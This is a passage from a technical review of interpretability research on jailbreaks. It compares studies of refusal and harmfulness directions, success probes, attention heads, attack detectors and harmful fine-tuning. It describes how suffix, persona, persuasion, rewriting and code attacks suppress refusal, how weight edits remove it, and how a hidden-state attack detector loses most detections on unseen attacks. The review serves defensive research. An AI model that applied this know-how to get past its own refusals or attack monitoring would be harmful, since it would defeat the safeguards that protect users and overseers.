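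Even if the transfer is real and specific, the attacks may not share a mechanism, because the vector may act downstream of the point where their routes differ. In the worked model of the previous section, route A weakens the harm signal and route B weakens the gain that turns harm into refusal. Both lower the refusal signal $r$ from 4 to 1. A vector learned from route A may capture only that drop of 3. Subtracting it raises $r$ back to 4 under either route, and the model refuses 97.7% of the time. Subtracting it also restores that refusal rate under a third mechanism, route C, which raises the threshold to 5, because $r$ goes from 4 to 7.

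Ball and colleagues show that one vector can counteract many attacks, which matters for defence. They also induced harmful answers by adding the vectors, much more successfully than by adding a random vector. These results locate something that influences refusal, but they don't show that the attacks themselves alter it at the same point.

### Probes that fail on new attacks

Kirch and colleagues asked whether a model's hidden states can be used to predict which jailbreak attempts will succeed. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and kept the unmodified requests as well, for a total of 10,800 prompts. They tested Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and an automatic judge labelled each response as a success or a failure.

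The researchers then trained three kinds of probe on the hidden state of the prompt's last token, averaged across layers. One was linear, and the other two were small neural networks that can detect more complicated patterns. Each training set had equal numbers of successful and failed jailbreak attempts. On new attempts using attack methods that were in the training data, accuracy was 70 to 77% for Gemma, 79 to 81% for Qwen and 81 to 89% for the other three models.

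To test transfer, the researchers trained probes on all but one attack method and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for the most successful methods. Average accuracy fell to 41–51% on Qwen, 47–61% on Gemma and 55–64% on the two Llama models, depending on the kind of probe. Ministral was the exception, at 74–79%. Individual results varied widely, with some probes exceeding 80% on some unseen attacks. When the researchers used the probes to guide changes to hidden states, compliance generally moved in the intended direction, so the probes had detected something relevant to behaviour.

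Kirch and colleagues infer that different attacks exploit "distinct, non-overlapping" features. The inference has some logic, but whether a probe transfers between attacks depends on which variable it uses, and training does not ensure that this is the one that matters. A probe that learns from route A that a weak harm signal predicts success will be useless under route B, where the harm signal stays at full strength, but one that learned to read the refusal signal would transfer between the two. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist that their probes could not detect.

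### Other reasons for a probe to fail

One possible explanation is a shortage of data. Attacks rarely succeeded on most of these models. The success rate was 4.8% on Llama 3.2 3B and 5.6% on Gemma, compared with 35.9% on Ministral, so balancing successes and failures meant discarding most of the failures. The test sets for familiar attacks held a fifth of the data, and their sizes imply about 790 training examples for Llama 3.2 3B and 4,550 for Ministral. Each hidden state in Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 dimensions, so a linear probe had several times as many weights as training examples and could easily fit accidental patterns. Ministral was the only one of the five models with more training examples than dimensions.

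Ministral was also the only model on which the probes transferred fairly well. The paper describes it as lacking explicit safety training, which could make its jailbreaks more uniform, but the larger training set for its probes is an equally plausible reason. Training probes on equally small samples from all five models would help separate the two explanations.

The held-out sets may also have been unbalanced. Most contained 300 attempts, the same as the number of requests, which suggests that they included every attempt with the held-out attack instead of a balanced selection. If so, 50% is the wrong baseline for a probe's accuracy. No attack on Llama 3.2 3B succeeded more than 14% of the time, so always predicting failure would have been right for at least 86% of attempts on that model. A probe could therefore exceed 80% on an unseen attack without having learned anything about jailbreaks.

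Accuracy can also fall below chance even when the probe still separates successes from failures. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 80% of successes and 80% of failures on familiar attacks. A new attack uses longer prompts, which raise all of the probe's scores by the same amount. The probe now correctly classifies 99% of successes but only 30% of failures. Its accuracy is 64.5% if successes and failures are equally common, and 37% if only one attempt in ten succeeds. The probe still ranks the attempts as well as before, but its threshold is now too low for the higher scores.

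AUROC avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance). If the scores in this example follow bell curves, AUROC is about 0.88 both before and after the shift. *MECHAUDIT-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect on real data, using a detector that looks for signs of an attack in hidden states. When the researchers applied the detector to a model they had not calibrated it for, and to a category of attack absent from its training, AUROC was still 0.915, but the detector caught only 5.0% of attacks at the old threshold.

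High accuracy on familiar attacks may be misleading. Suppose two attacks are each attempted 300 times, and one succeeds 40% of the time and the other 4%. A researcher keeps all 132 successes and a random selection of 132 failures. A probe that only identifies the attack, predicting success for the stronger one and failure for the weaker one, will be right about 76% of the time without detecting any difference between successful and failed attempts with the same attack. Its accuracy would collapse on a third attack, for which it has no success rate to rely on, even if all three attacks worked in exactly the same way.

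Guo and colleagues found signs of this in their own data when they tried to predict success from hidden states in 40,640 attempts, covering 194 combinations of attack and model. The AUROC was 0.656 when they pooled all the attempts, but fell to 0.512 when they gave each combination equal weight so that differences in success rates between attacks could not help. The drop shows how much pooling can contribute, but it doesn't prove that Kirch and colleagues' probes relied on such differences, since the attacks, most of the models and the measurements were different.

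Researchers could test some of these explanations by training the probe on an attack and then trying it on a reworded version of the same attack. If the probe fails there too, its failure on a different family of attacks is weak evidence that those attacks work through a distinct mechanism.

### Withholding whole categories of attack

Guo and colleagues ran the broadest transfer test of the three studies. Their "40 attack mechanisms" are 40 published attack techniques, not 40 causal processes inside a model. The techniques fall into eight categories of five, and some, such as planting false documents in a database that the model retrieves from, are not jailbreaks in the usual sense. The study used five models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek, Gemma and GPT-OSS families.

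For each technique and model, the researchers compared 500 attacked prompts with clean versions of the same tasks and measured how far the hidden state at the final prompt token shifted at each layer. They summarised each technique by features such as the size of the largest shift and the depth at which it occurred. Then they withheld one technique at a time and assigned it to the category whose average features were closest to its own. This put 33 of the 40 techniques (82.5%) in the right category. When category labels were reassigned at random, accuracy was 25% or less in 95% of trials.

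Success and refusal rates alone identified the category for 34 of the 40 techniques. Those rates cannot establish a mechanism, so one can evidently recover the categories without knowing the mechanisms. Recovering them from hidden states therefore doesn't show that there are eight internal mechanisms. Related techniques may simply resemble each other in wording, length and effectiveness. Guo and colleagues say that their results do not show where in the model an attack has its causal effect.

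Their detector transferred well on models for which they had calibrated it. With an entire category of attack missing from its training, it still caught 78.1% of attacks and raised false alarms on 0.66% of benign inputs. This does not establish a common mechanism, because the detector responds to attempts whether or not they succeed. Part of it measures only how far an input lies from normal ones, and an attack can be unusual in ways that don't affect refusal. Detection based on surface wording also transfers. A detector that used only short sequences of the prompt's text caught an average of 92.7% of attempts with unseen techniques, compared with 81.1% for the detector based on hidden states, although it caught no attempts that used its worst technique.

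### How both results can hold for one model

Both studies that seemed to disagree tested Llama 3.2 3B, so a difference between models can't fully explain the disagreement. On that model, Ball and colleagues' jailbreak vectors reduced the success rate of previously successful attacks to 14.1%, compared with 57.2% for a random vector. This was still the weakest transfer among their seven models. Kirch and colleagues' probes averaged 55 to 64% on unseen attacks.

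The two methods measure different things. A jailbreak vector is the difference between attacked and plain versions of a request, so it contains whatever the attack usually adds. A probe for success compares attempts that succeeded with attempts that failed, and nearly all of these are attacked prompts. An effect that the attack has equally on both groups doesn't help the probe distinguish them.

In the worked model, suppose every attack lowers the refusal signal from 4 to 2, which is exactly the threshold. The model then refuses half of the attempts, and which ones it refuses depends on random noise. A jailbreak vector from any attack could capture the drop of 2, and subtracting it would restore the normal refusal rate of 97.7% under every attack. But the refusal signal would be the same in successful and failed attempts, so a probe would have to rely on incidental differences in its training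 data, which might well disappear with a new attack. Vectors would therefore transfer between attacks while probes would not, even though every attack changed the same variable.

Conversely, attacks could alter different upstream variables, and a vector acting further downstream could still stop them all. To tell which case holds, a researcher would have to measure the upstream variables separately, beginning with whether the model still represents the request as harmful.

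## Measuring harm recognition and refusal separately

In the worked model, a researcher who could read both the harm and refusal signals could tell the three routes apart, because both signals are weak under route A, only the refusal signal is weak under route B, and neither is weak under route C. Real models don't have labelled variables, so the researcher first has to find something in the hidden states that tracks harm independently of refusal. This is difficult because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so almost anything that tracks harm or refusal tracks both.

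### Learning from the exceptions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for the two signals at different tokens in three chat models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B). They used the last token of the request and the last post-instruction token, just before the answer begins. They chose these tokens after finding that the models refused plainly worded harmful requests less often without the chat-template markers that follow the request. Refusal rates fell from 100% to 85.3% on Llama 2, from 98% to 81.3% on Qwen2 and from 96% to 58.9% on Llama 3. The models can draw on the whole request at both tokens, so they apparently form part of their refusal only while processing the markers.

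To find out what each token encodes, Zhao and colleagues used cases in which harm and refusal come apart. Some harmful requests get an answer without any attack, and models sometimes refuse harmless ones. Llama 3, for example, would not explain the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company". At each layer and token, the researchers averaged the hidden states of refused harmful requests to get a centre $m_1$, and those of answered harmless requests to get a centre $m_0$. They then scored each exceptional case by which centre its hidden state $h$ was closer to:

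$$\Delta(h) = \cos(h, m_1) - \cos(h, m_0)$$

A positive score means that the request resembles the harmful requests that the model refused. If a token encodes harm, harmful requests that the model answered should score positive and harmless requests that it refused should score negative. If the token encodes refusal, the signs should be reversed. At the request's last token, the scores matched the harm pattern on all three models. At the last post-instruction token, they matched the refusal pattern, although on Llama 2 only in the later layers. The researchers also tested neighbouring tokens, and the request's last token was the only one where the scores matched the harm pattern for both kinds of request on every model.

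Many of the refused harmless requests contain words such as "kill" or "strangle", so a score that only detected violent vocabulary would have placed them on the harmful side. This makes the result more convincing. However, the researchers included some similar requests, which the models had answered, when computing the harmless centre, so the result is less convincing than it first appears.

### Changing the judgement of harm

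Zhao and colleagues then subtracted $m_0$ from $m_1$ at each token, a method called difference-in-means. The result at the request's last token is their harmfulness direction, and the result at the last post-instruction token is their refusal direction. Both directions come from the same two groups of requests, and only the token differs. Their names therefore depend on the clustering result and on the effects of adding the vectors to hidden states.

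Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to harmless requests can make a model refuse them. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of these requests with the harmfulness direction and up to 100% with the refusal direction, depending on the layer. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models. But these refusals, like those that Arditi and colleagues induced, don't show whether the model's judgement of the request changed.

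Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model, after each request, whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Judging a request harmful should then lead to "Certainly", while a tendency to refuse would favour "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", and subtracting it from harmful requests did the reverse. The same vector can produce refusals in one setting and "Certainly" in another, so it does more than make refusing words likelier. This is good evidence that it influences how the model judges the request.

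The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Adding this direction to harmless requests mostly left the answer at "No", and subtracting it from harmful ones left it at "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the direction doesn't change the judgement of harm. But adding it also directly favours the word "No", which would hide a change in judgement. For example, if adding it made a harmless request seem harmful, which favoured "Certainly" by 2 units, but also directly favoured "No" by 3, the answer would still be "No".

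Swapping the answer words would help separate these effects. A direct push towards "No" would favour that answer equally under both wordings, whereas a change in judgement would make "No" more likely under one and less likely under the other. In all the questions that Zhao and colleagues list, "Certainly" is the answer that indicates harm.

The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the appended question, but they added the refusal direction to every token because it had little effect when added only to the earlier ones. That lack of effect may be the better evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm, since there was no direct push towards "No" that could hide a change. But the researchers extracted the refusal direction at a template marker, so it might have no meaning at the tokens of a request.

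### Attacks that leave the harm reading in place

Zhao and colleagues then computed the score at the request's last token, averaged over layers, for successful attacks from three families: optimised suffixes, persuasive rewording, and templates that place the request inside a role or scenario. The table shows how often the score still classed the request as harmful. The "no attack" column covers harmful requests that the model answered anyway.

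| Model | No attack | Suffix | Persuasion | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.9% | 100.0% | 41.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.3% | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.6% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

Suffix attacks mostly left the harm reading in place on all three models. The corresponding refusal score was generally negative under suffixes and templates, which fits route B. This result also agrees with Arditi and colleagues' finding that a suffix lowered the projection onto the refusal direction in a smaller Qwen model. Persuasion removed the harm reading from more than half of the successful attempts on Llama 2 but from only a quarter on Qwen2, while templates removed it more often on Qwen2 than on Llama 2. A family of attacks evidently doesn't have the same signature on every model.

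A low harm reading under persuasion may be accurate. Persuasive rewording can turn a demand for attack instructions into a request for a hypothetical exercise about defence, which may be less harmful. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, flagged only 0 to 17.8% of these persuasive prompts as unsafe. The attack may therefore have changed the request more than it changed how the model processes it.

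High scores also need a control, but Zhao and colleagues report no comparable figures for harmless requests with the same suffixes or templates attached. If a nonsensical suffix raised the score by itself, a figure of 100% would be weak evidence that the model still registered the harm. The score correctly classified 78.5 to 100% of refused harmless requests as harmless, but those requests contained no attack. The researchers also acknowledge that zero may not be the best threshold.

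The model may not represent harmfulness as a single direction either. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate and harassment had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the equivalent refusal directions. Subtracting the hate-and-harassment direction from requests in that category made the model answer "No" to the question about harm every time, but subtracting the political-campaigning direction did so only 32% of the time.

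The choice of examples can greatly affect how much harm the score detects. On a separate collection of harmful text, the Qwen2 score detected only 20 to 51% of cases, depending on the category. Adding a few examples from the relevant category raised this to 83 to 95%. A low rate can mean that the examples didn't cover that kind of harm, so the 53.5% for templates on Qwen2 doesn't establish that the model failed to register harm in the rest.

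Zhao and colleagues also found that the harm score hardly changed when they retrained models to comply with harmful requests. Route B may therefore describe some weight attacks as well as some prompt attacks.

### Opposite patterns on Llama-3.1-8B

The attacks discussed so far reduce refusal without removing the harm reading. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found an attack with the opposite pattern. They extracted the two directions at the same tokens, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and measured how far successful attacks extended along each. The attacks gave the model a persona, repeatedly rewrote the request with another model's help, or disguised it as code. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 27 of 32, were as follows.

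| Request | Harm reading | Refusal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no attack | High | High |
| Persona | High | Low |
| Repeated rewriting | Low | High |
| Code | Low | Low |
| Harmless, no attack | Low | Low |

The persona and rewriting results resemble a double dissociation, because each attack lowers the reading that the other leaves high. This is hard to explain with a single variable. If both readings rose and fell with it, the attack with the lower harm reading would also have the lower refusal reading.

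The persona attack fits route B of the worked model and the code attack fits route A, but the rewriting attack fits none of its routes. In the worked model, a weak harm signal produces a weak refusal signal unless the gain increases. The rewriting attack also succeeded despite a high refusal reading, so a high reading was evidently not enough to make the language model refuse. This result doesn't fit Chua and colleagues' summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. Something else must affect the outcome, either at the end of the prompt or after the answer begins.

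They also measured hidden states during the answer, using separate directions extracted from the first 32 tokens of responses. Both readings were high under the persona and rewriting attacks, and moderate under the code attack. Chua and colleagues infer that the model recognises harm while writing the answer even when it did not recognise harm in the prompt. This is plausible, but by then the model is processing harmful text it has written, so a high harm reading doesn't show that the original request registered as harmful. They also plotted each type of attack at the token where its reading peaked, which favours high values.

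### What could produce the same pattern

The opposite patterns are clear on only one model. On Qwen2.5-7B, Chua and colleagues describe moderate to high readings on both directions for both the persona and rewriting attacks, but elsewhere in the paper they say that rewriting made the harm reading negative on Qwen too. Unless the underlying measurements resolve that conflict, the Qwen2.5-7B results do not clearly replicate the pattern.

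Chua and colleagues found that the directions were most clearly separated at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B and overlapped considerably at layer 12. The harm readings do not depend on layer 27 alone, since the persona attack kept a positive reading from layer 12 to layer 28 and the rewriting attack had a negative one at nearly every layer. But the rewriting effect was strongest in the first few and last few layers. Little of a request's meaning has been processed by the first layers, so part of the effect probably comes from the request's wording.

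An attack can also change the word at the measured token. A persona prompt may end with the original harmful request, while a rewritten request ends differently and a disguised one may end in code. The persona attack could keep its harm reading just because the text there has not changed. Researchers could check this by applying the same three attacks to harmless requests. If the attacks shifted the harm reading by the same amount, the shift would reflect the format rather than the model's judgement of the content.

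Zhao and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions, but they extracted the two at different tokens, so the low overlap is not strong evidence that the directions represent separate concepts. A single concept can have nearly perpendicular directions at different positions. On Qwen2.5-7B at layer 12, Chua and colleagues found similarities of only 0.19 between the harmfulness directions for the prompt and the answer, and 0.10 between the two refusal directions.

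At layer 27 of the same model, the harmfulness and refusal directions within the answer had a similarity of 0.69. This was more than twice the similarity between either concept's directions at different positions, so position apparently affected the directions more than concept did. In Llama-3.1-8B at that layer, the harmfulness and refusal directions within the answer had a similarity of only 0.27, and each concept's directions stayed aligned across positions. The evidence for two distinct concepts is therefore stronger in Llama-3.1-8B.

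Perpendicular directions can be causally dependent. The worked model could represent harm and refusal on perpendicular axes and still compute one signal from the other.

Chua and colleagues also trained models to activate both directions together on harmful requests. If the code attack really produces neither signal, this training should help less against it than against rewriting. On Llama-3.1-8B, the training lowered the harmfulness score of the model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.47 to 0.06 under rewriting but only from 0.35 to 0.29 under the code attack. However, ordinary refusal training also lowered the score under rewriting, to 0.047, and raised it to 0.455 under the code attack. The difference between the attacks may therefore have a more general cause, such as how closely each resembles the training examples.

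### Components that favour "Sure" or "Sorry"

A different approach is to measure the parts of the network that produce refusals. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for doing this, and *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the same team, developed it further. Both studies cover seven attack methods and five models: Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B, and Vicuna 7B and 13B.

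The researchers first trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. They then found the words that each end of a probe's direction most favours in the model's output, such as "Sure" and "Sorry" on Llama 2 7B. Next, they measured how much each component contributes directly to those two words. For a component whose output is the vector $o$, the contribution to refusal is

$$o \cdot u_{\text{Sorry}} - o \cdot u_{\text{Sure}}$$

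where $u_w$ is the vector that the model uses to compute the score for word $w$. On Llama 2 7B, the largest contribution to refusal came from one attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens) in layer 21. The largest contribution to affirmation came from a head in layer 26.

The table shows how active these two heads were in Llama 2 7B under each attack. For the refusal head, 1 is its activity on plain harmful requests, and for the affirmation head, 1 is its activity on harmless requests.

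| Request | Affirmation head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no attack | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Harmful, no attack | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Optimised suffix | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Repeated rewriting | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Request nested in another task | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Nested fiction | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Code format | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Prompts from a genetic algorithm | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Mutated templates | 0.07 | 0.28 |

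He and colleagues conclude that all the attacks suppress refusal components and strengthen affirmative ones, to different degrees. The measurements support the claim about affirmation, although the genetic algorithm's prompts raised the affirmation head's activity by only 0.04. They don't support the claim about refusal, because the suffix and rewriting attacks left the refusal head's activity practically unchanged.

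On Llama 2 7B, the suffix attack had a large effect on the affirmation head and almost none on the refusal head, while mutated templates had a large effect on the refusal head and very little on the affirmation head. If the attacks differed only in degree, the one with the larger effect on one head would also have the larger effect on the other. The attacks therefore differ in kind, at least in which of these heads they affect.

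This difference does not yet establish distinct causal mechanisms, because the method measures only what a head contributes directly to two words. It does not measure the head's effects through later layers or test whether restoring the head's normal activity would make the attack fail. The pattern also varies between models. Mutated templates lowered the refusal head's activity to 0.28 on Llama 2 7B but left it at 1.00 on Vicuna 7B, a retrained version of Llama 2 whose refusal and affirmation heads are in the same places.

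Some of the difference may instead come from how the answers begin. He and colleagues found that some successful attacks get a direct answer, while others get a refusal that later turns into compliance. In one genetic-algorithm example, the refusal head was active during the opening refusal and became less active as the model began to help. In one nested-fiction example, it never became very active. Measurements at the start of the answer would differ between these attacks even if the same process eventually produced compliance in both. A fairer comparison would use only attempts whose answers begin the same way.

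Timing could matter even more in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models in these studies answer directly, so the last token of the prompt immediately precedes the answer. A reasoning model could change course many times after that point, so researchers would have to measure the harm and refusal signals throughout the reasoning to see when the two separate.

The probes in *JailbreakScope* may partly measure refusal rather than harm. The paper describes them as measuring the model's perception of harm, and reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between their readings and the activity of the heads. But it chose the heads using words derived from the probes' own directions, so some correlation is to be expected. Those words included "Sure", "Sorry" and "cannot", which have more to do with refusal than with harm. The probes also read the last token of the prompt. If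 the prompt includes its closing template markers, that is where Zhao and colleagues found refusal.

The two studies appear to conflict on whether models still recognise repeatedly rewritten requests as harmful. In the study by He and colleagues, Llama 2 7B still encoded such requests as harmful in its final layers, whereas Chua and colleagues found a negative harm reading for them on Llama-3.1-8B. The conflict disappears if the probes used by He and colleagues mainly track refusal, because their result would then agree with Chua and colleagues' finding that rewriting leaves the refusal signal high.

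## Models altered in different ways that comply equally

Most of the attacks compared so far change the prompt, so part of any difference in hidden states may come from the wording. Attacks that change the model's weights avoid this problem, because a researcher can give the same prompts to the original model and to several altered copies. Any difference between their hidden states must then come from the alterations. But retraining can change much besides refusal, and perhaps only some of those changes make the model comply.

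Kabir and Tiganj (2026) compared three ways of altering the weights of the chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers that comply with harmful requests. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and rewards it for complying. Direction removal edits the weights so that the model can no longer use its refusal direction. They conclude that the resulting models comply equally but have failed in different ways. In their account, fine-tuning damages the model broadly, direction removal suppresses one localised feature, and reinforcement learning leaves the model able to recognise harm but makes it comply anyway.

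### How equal the compliance was

An automatic judge scored the models' answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and all three methods of altering them brought both models close to 5. On AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests, the averages after reinforcement learning were 4.99 for Qwen and 4.98 for Llama. After fine-tuning they were 4.54 and 4.83.

Averages this close to the maximum can hide sizeable differences, much as refusal rates near zero can. If every answer scored either 1 or 5, an average of 4.54 would mean that 11.5% of answers scored 1, compared with 0.25% for an average of 4.99.

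On another test, which pooled prompts from HarmBench and BabyBLUE (a benchmark meant to screen out answers that only look harmful), Llama's compliance rate was 46.0% after fine-tuning, 77.6% after direction removal and 80.7% after reinforcement learning. The last two rates are still fairly close, but the rate after fine-tuning is more than 30 points lower, far outside the equivalence margins of 3 to 10 points that other studies have used. Whether the fine-tuned Llama model matches the others therefore depends on the measure. Its lower rate doesn't necessarily mean it refused more often, since a damaged model may attempt an answer and fail.

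### Whether the models still judge requests to be harmful

Kabir and Tiganj asked each model to audit harmful requests instead of answering them. The model rated how clearly a request violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. Models altered by reinforcement learning largely kept the original models' judgement, although they complied with nearly all such requests when asked directly. The judgement of fine-tuned models collapsed.

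The researchers computed the ratings from the probabilities the model gave to the possible labels, so a model could not fail by answering in the wrong format. But a fine-tuned model might have lost the ability to use a rating scale at all. Asking it to rate something unrelated to safety, such as each request's difficulty, would check for this.

The collapse may be compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that retraining hardly changed their harm score, although the two results seem to conflict. Zhao and colleagues read hidden states, while Kabir and Tiganj asked for a verdict, and a model's hidden states can contain information that it doesn't use in its answers. The two studies also trained different models in different ways.

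The models' general descriptions of themselves were of little use. In sample answers, the Qwen models altered by reinforcement learning and by direction removal described themselves as no more likely than a typical assistant to comply with harmful requests. The Llama models altered in the same ways described themselves as more likely to comply, but so did the original Llama model.

A model that can still recognise harm might refuse a request if it is prompted to consider the harm first. Kabir and Tiganj tested this with a safety-reflection prompt, which told the model to think about whether a request was unsafe before answering. They reported two sets of average harmfulness scores for the test, and the two sets are inconsistent for Llama.

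| Model and route | One set | The other set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 4.99 → 1.53 | 5.00 → 1.00 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 4.98 → 2.56 | 5.00 → 2.70 |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | 4.54 → 4.29 | 4.8 → 4.1 |
| Llama, fine-tuning | 4.83 → 4.78 | 4.9 → 2.5 |

For Qwen, the reflection prompt has a large effect after reinforcement learning and a small one after fine-tuning in both sets. For Llama, one set shows the same contrast, but in the other the prompt worked about equally well after either kind of training. Only the Qwen results therefore consistently support the claim that fine-tuned models do not respond to reflection. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that they did not repeat the training with different random seeds. If the two sets come from separate training runs, the Llama results show how misleading a single run can be.

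Even the clear result for Qwen doesn't show which internal variable reflection changes, because a stronger harm signal, a higher gain or a lower threshold would each bring refusals back.

### Damage that accompanies compliance

Fine-tuning caused the broadest loss of general ability, while reinforcement learning largely preserved it. This difference doesn't show that the loss made the fine-tuned models comply, or that fine-tuning has to cause such a loss.

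The amount of damage can depend heavily on how the training is done. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) trained models on harmless tasks and measured what the models forgot. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools under two configurations. The gentler one scored 1.03 percentage points lower than the other on the new task but 9.27 points higher on a set of earlier abilities. On Llama-3.1-8B, the paper found a configuration that matched reinforcement learning on general-knowledge questions with essentially no forgetting. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, had the most influence. Kabir and Tiganj used a much higher learning rate for fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge that they did not match the training across routes. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the two methods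 compute their updates differently, but the damage may come partly from the configuration rather than from fine-tuning itself.

The training method also appears to matter. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-3B, using science questions. Fine-tuning taught the task faster but disrupted more of the model's existing circuits, the groups of components that work together on a task. Both studies used harmless tasks, so neither settles how much of the damage in Kabir and Tiganj's models was avoidable.

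One way to test whether damage to a model causes it to comply with harmful requests is to change only the damage. Kabir and Tiganj did this with models that, as a side effect of reinforcement learning, began accepting impossible tasks and inventing facts about things that don't exist. For example, the models claimed to have sent emails they had no way to send. Further training greatly reduced this false acceptance but did not restore safety. False acceptance was therefore not what kept the models complying with harmful requests, although a general push to comply may originally have produced both.

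The same approach could test the effects of fine-tuning. Researchers could look for gentler training that produces equal compliance, then repeat the audit. If this model still recognised harm, the original model's failure to do so would have been a side effect of the harsher training. Researchers could also apply the original training configuration to harmless examples. If that caused similar damage but left refusals intact, the damage alone would not explain the compliance.

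### Comparing whole sets of hidden states

Kabir and Tiganj also measured how similar each altered model's hidden states were to the original's, using centred kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA). Both compare how two models arrange the same prompts relative to one another. RSA computes the distance between every pair of prompts in each model, then correlates the two sets of distances.

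CKA, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) used to compare image-recognition networks, works with products instead of distances. Let $X$ hold the original model's hidden states at one layer, with one row per prompt, and let $Y$ hold the altered model's. Subtract the average row from each to get $\bar{X}$ and $\bar{Y}$, and compute $K = \bar{X}\bar{X}^\top$ and $L = \bar{Y}\bar{Y}^\top$. Each entry of $K$ or $L$ is then a measure of how similar two prompts are within one model. Linear CKA is

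$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L \rangle}{\sqrt{\langle K, K \rangle \, \langle L, L \rangle}}$$

where $\langle K, L \rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A value of 1 means that both models arrange the prompts in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale.

By both CKA and RSA, and in both model families, reinforcement learning left the hidden states most like the original model's, with most of the change in the later layers. Fine-tuning changed them most, throughout the network. Direction removal resembled reinforcement learning in Qwen, but with larger changes in the deeper layers. In Llama, the changes from direction removal began much earlier in the network. The agreement between CKA and RSA adds little confidence because the two measures are closely related. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) shows that a distance built from the same quantities as CKA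 is equivalent to comparing centred tables of pairwise distances, which is similar to what RSA does.

Neither high nor low similarity is strong evidence about refusal. CKA subtracts the average hidden state, so it stays at exactly 1 at a layer where an experimenter adds the same vector to every hidden state, as Arditi and colleagues did to induce refusals. RSA based on cosine distances, which Kabir and Tiganj used, would generally detect the change. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes the opposite problem, in which moving a single example in one of two identical sets of hidden states reduced CKA almost to zero without affecting how well the hidden states separated the classes.

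CKA can also be too high when there are more dimensions than prompts, as Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) showed in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. For two unrelated sets of random numbers, with $n$ prompts and $p$ dimensions each, an approximation that they cite simplifies to

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{p}{p + n + 1}$$

Kabir and Tiganj used 128 harmful prompts, and each hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions, so random numbers would have a CKA of about 0.97. Real hidden states vary mainly along far fewer dimensions, so the inflation is smaller. It should affect the three routes about equally, which makes their ranking more trustworthy than the values. Murphy and colleagues recommend a corrected version of CKA and a control that shuffles the rows in one set. With the correction, mismatched prompts should score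 near zero.

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) proposes judging similarity measures by how well they track differences in what networks can do. By that standard, overall similarity is a poor guide to compliance. Reinforcement learning changed the hidden states least but produced the highest compliance in the comparisons above, so a model can evidently stop refusing without a large overall change. Kabir and Tiganj treat the similarity measures as descriptive.

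Kabir and Tiganj also used reinforcement learning to train separate models, each on a single category of harm, such as privacy violations or deception. These models' hidden states were more similar to one another than to the original model's, and most of the models complied with harmful requests in all 16 categories tested. Kabir and Tiganj interpret this similarity as convergence on a shared unsafe representation. But the models all had the same starting point and kind of training, which could make them similar for reasons unrelated to harm. A model trained in the same way to do something harmless would be a useful comparison.

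### What remains of the refusal direction

A measurement along the refusal direction is more specific than overall similarity. Let $\hat{r}$ be the original model's refusal direction, and let $d$ be the difference between its average hidden states for harmful and benign prompts. If $d'$ is the same difference in an altered model, the share of the gap that survives along the original direction is

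$$\frac{\hat{r}^\top d'}{\hat{r}^\top d}$$

Reinforcement learning preserved much more of this gap than fine-tuning did, and direction removal preserved almost none. The direction-removal result is a check that the edit worked, since the edit was meant to eliminate this component. Comparing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning is more informative, but a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a weaker signal, because training may have rotated the signal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of models that write code, found that harmful fine-tuning rotated harmfulness-related directions by an average of 54.4°. A signal rotated by that angle at full strength would be only 58% as large when measured along the original direction.

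Zhao and colleagues addressed this problem by extracting a new direction after harmful fine-tuning. They again subtracted average hidden states, but the altered model now complied with both harmful and harmless requests. Adding the new direction still made the model refuse harmless requests at high rates, although the effect weakened slightly with more training. The fine-tuned model could therefore still refuse, but its ordinary response to harmful requests no longer triggered refusal.

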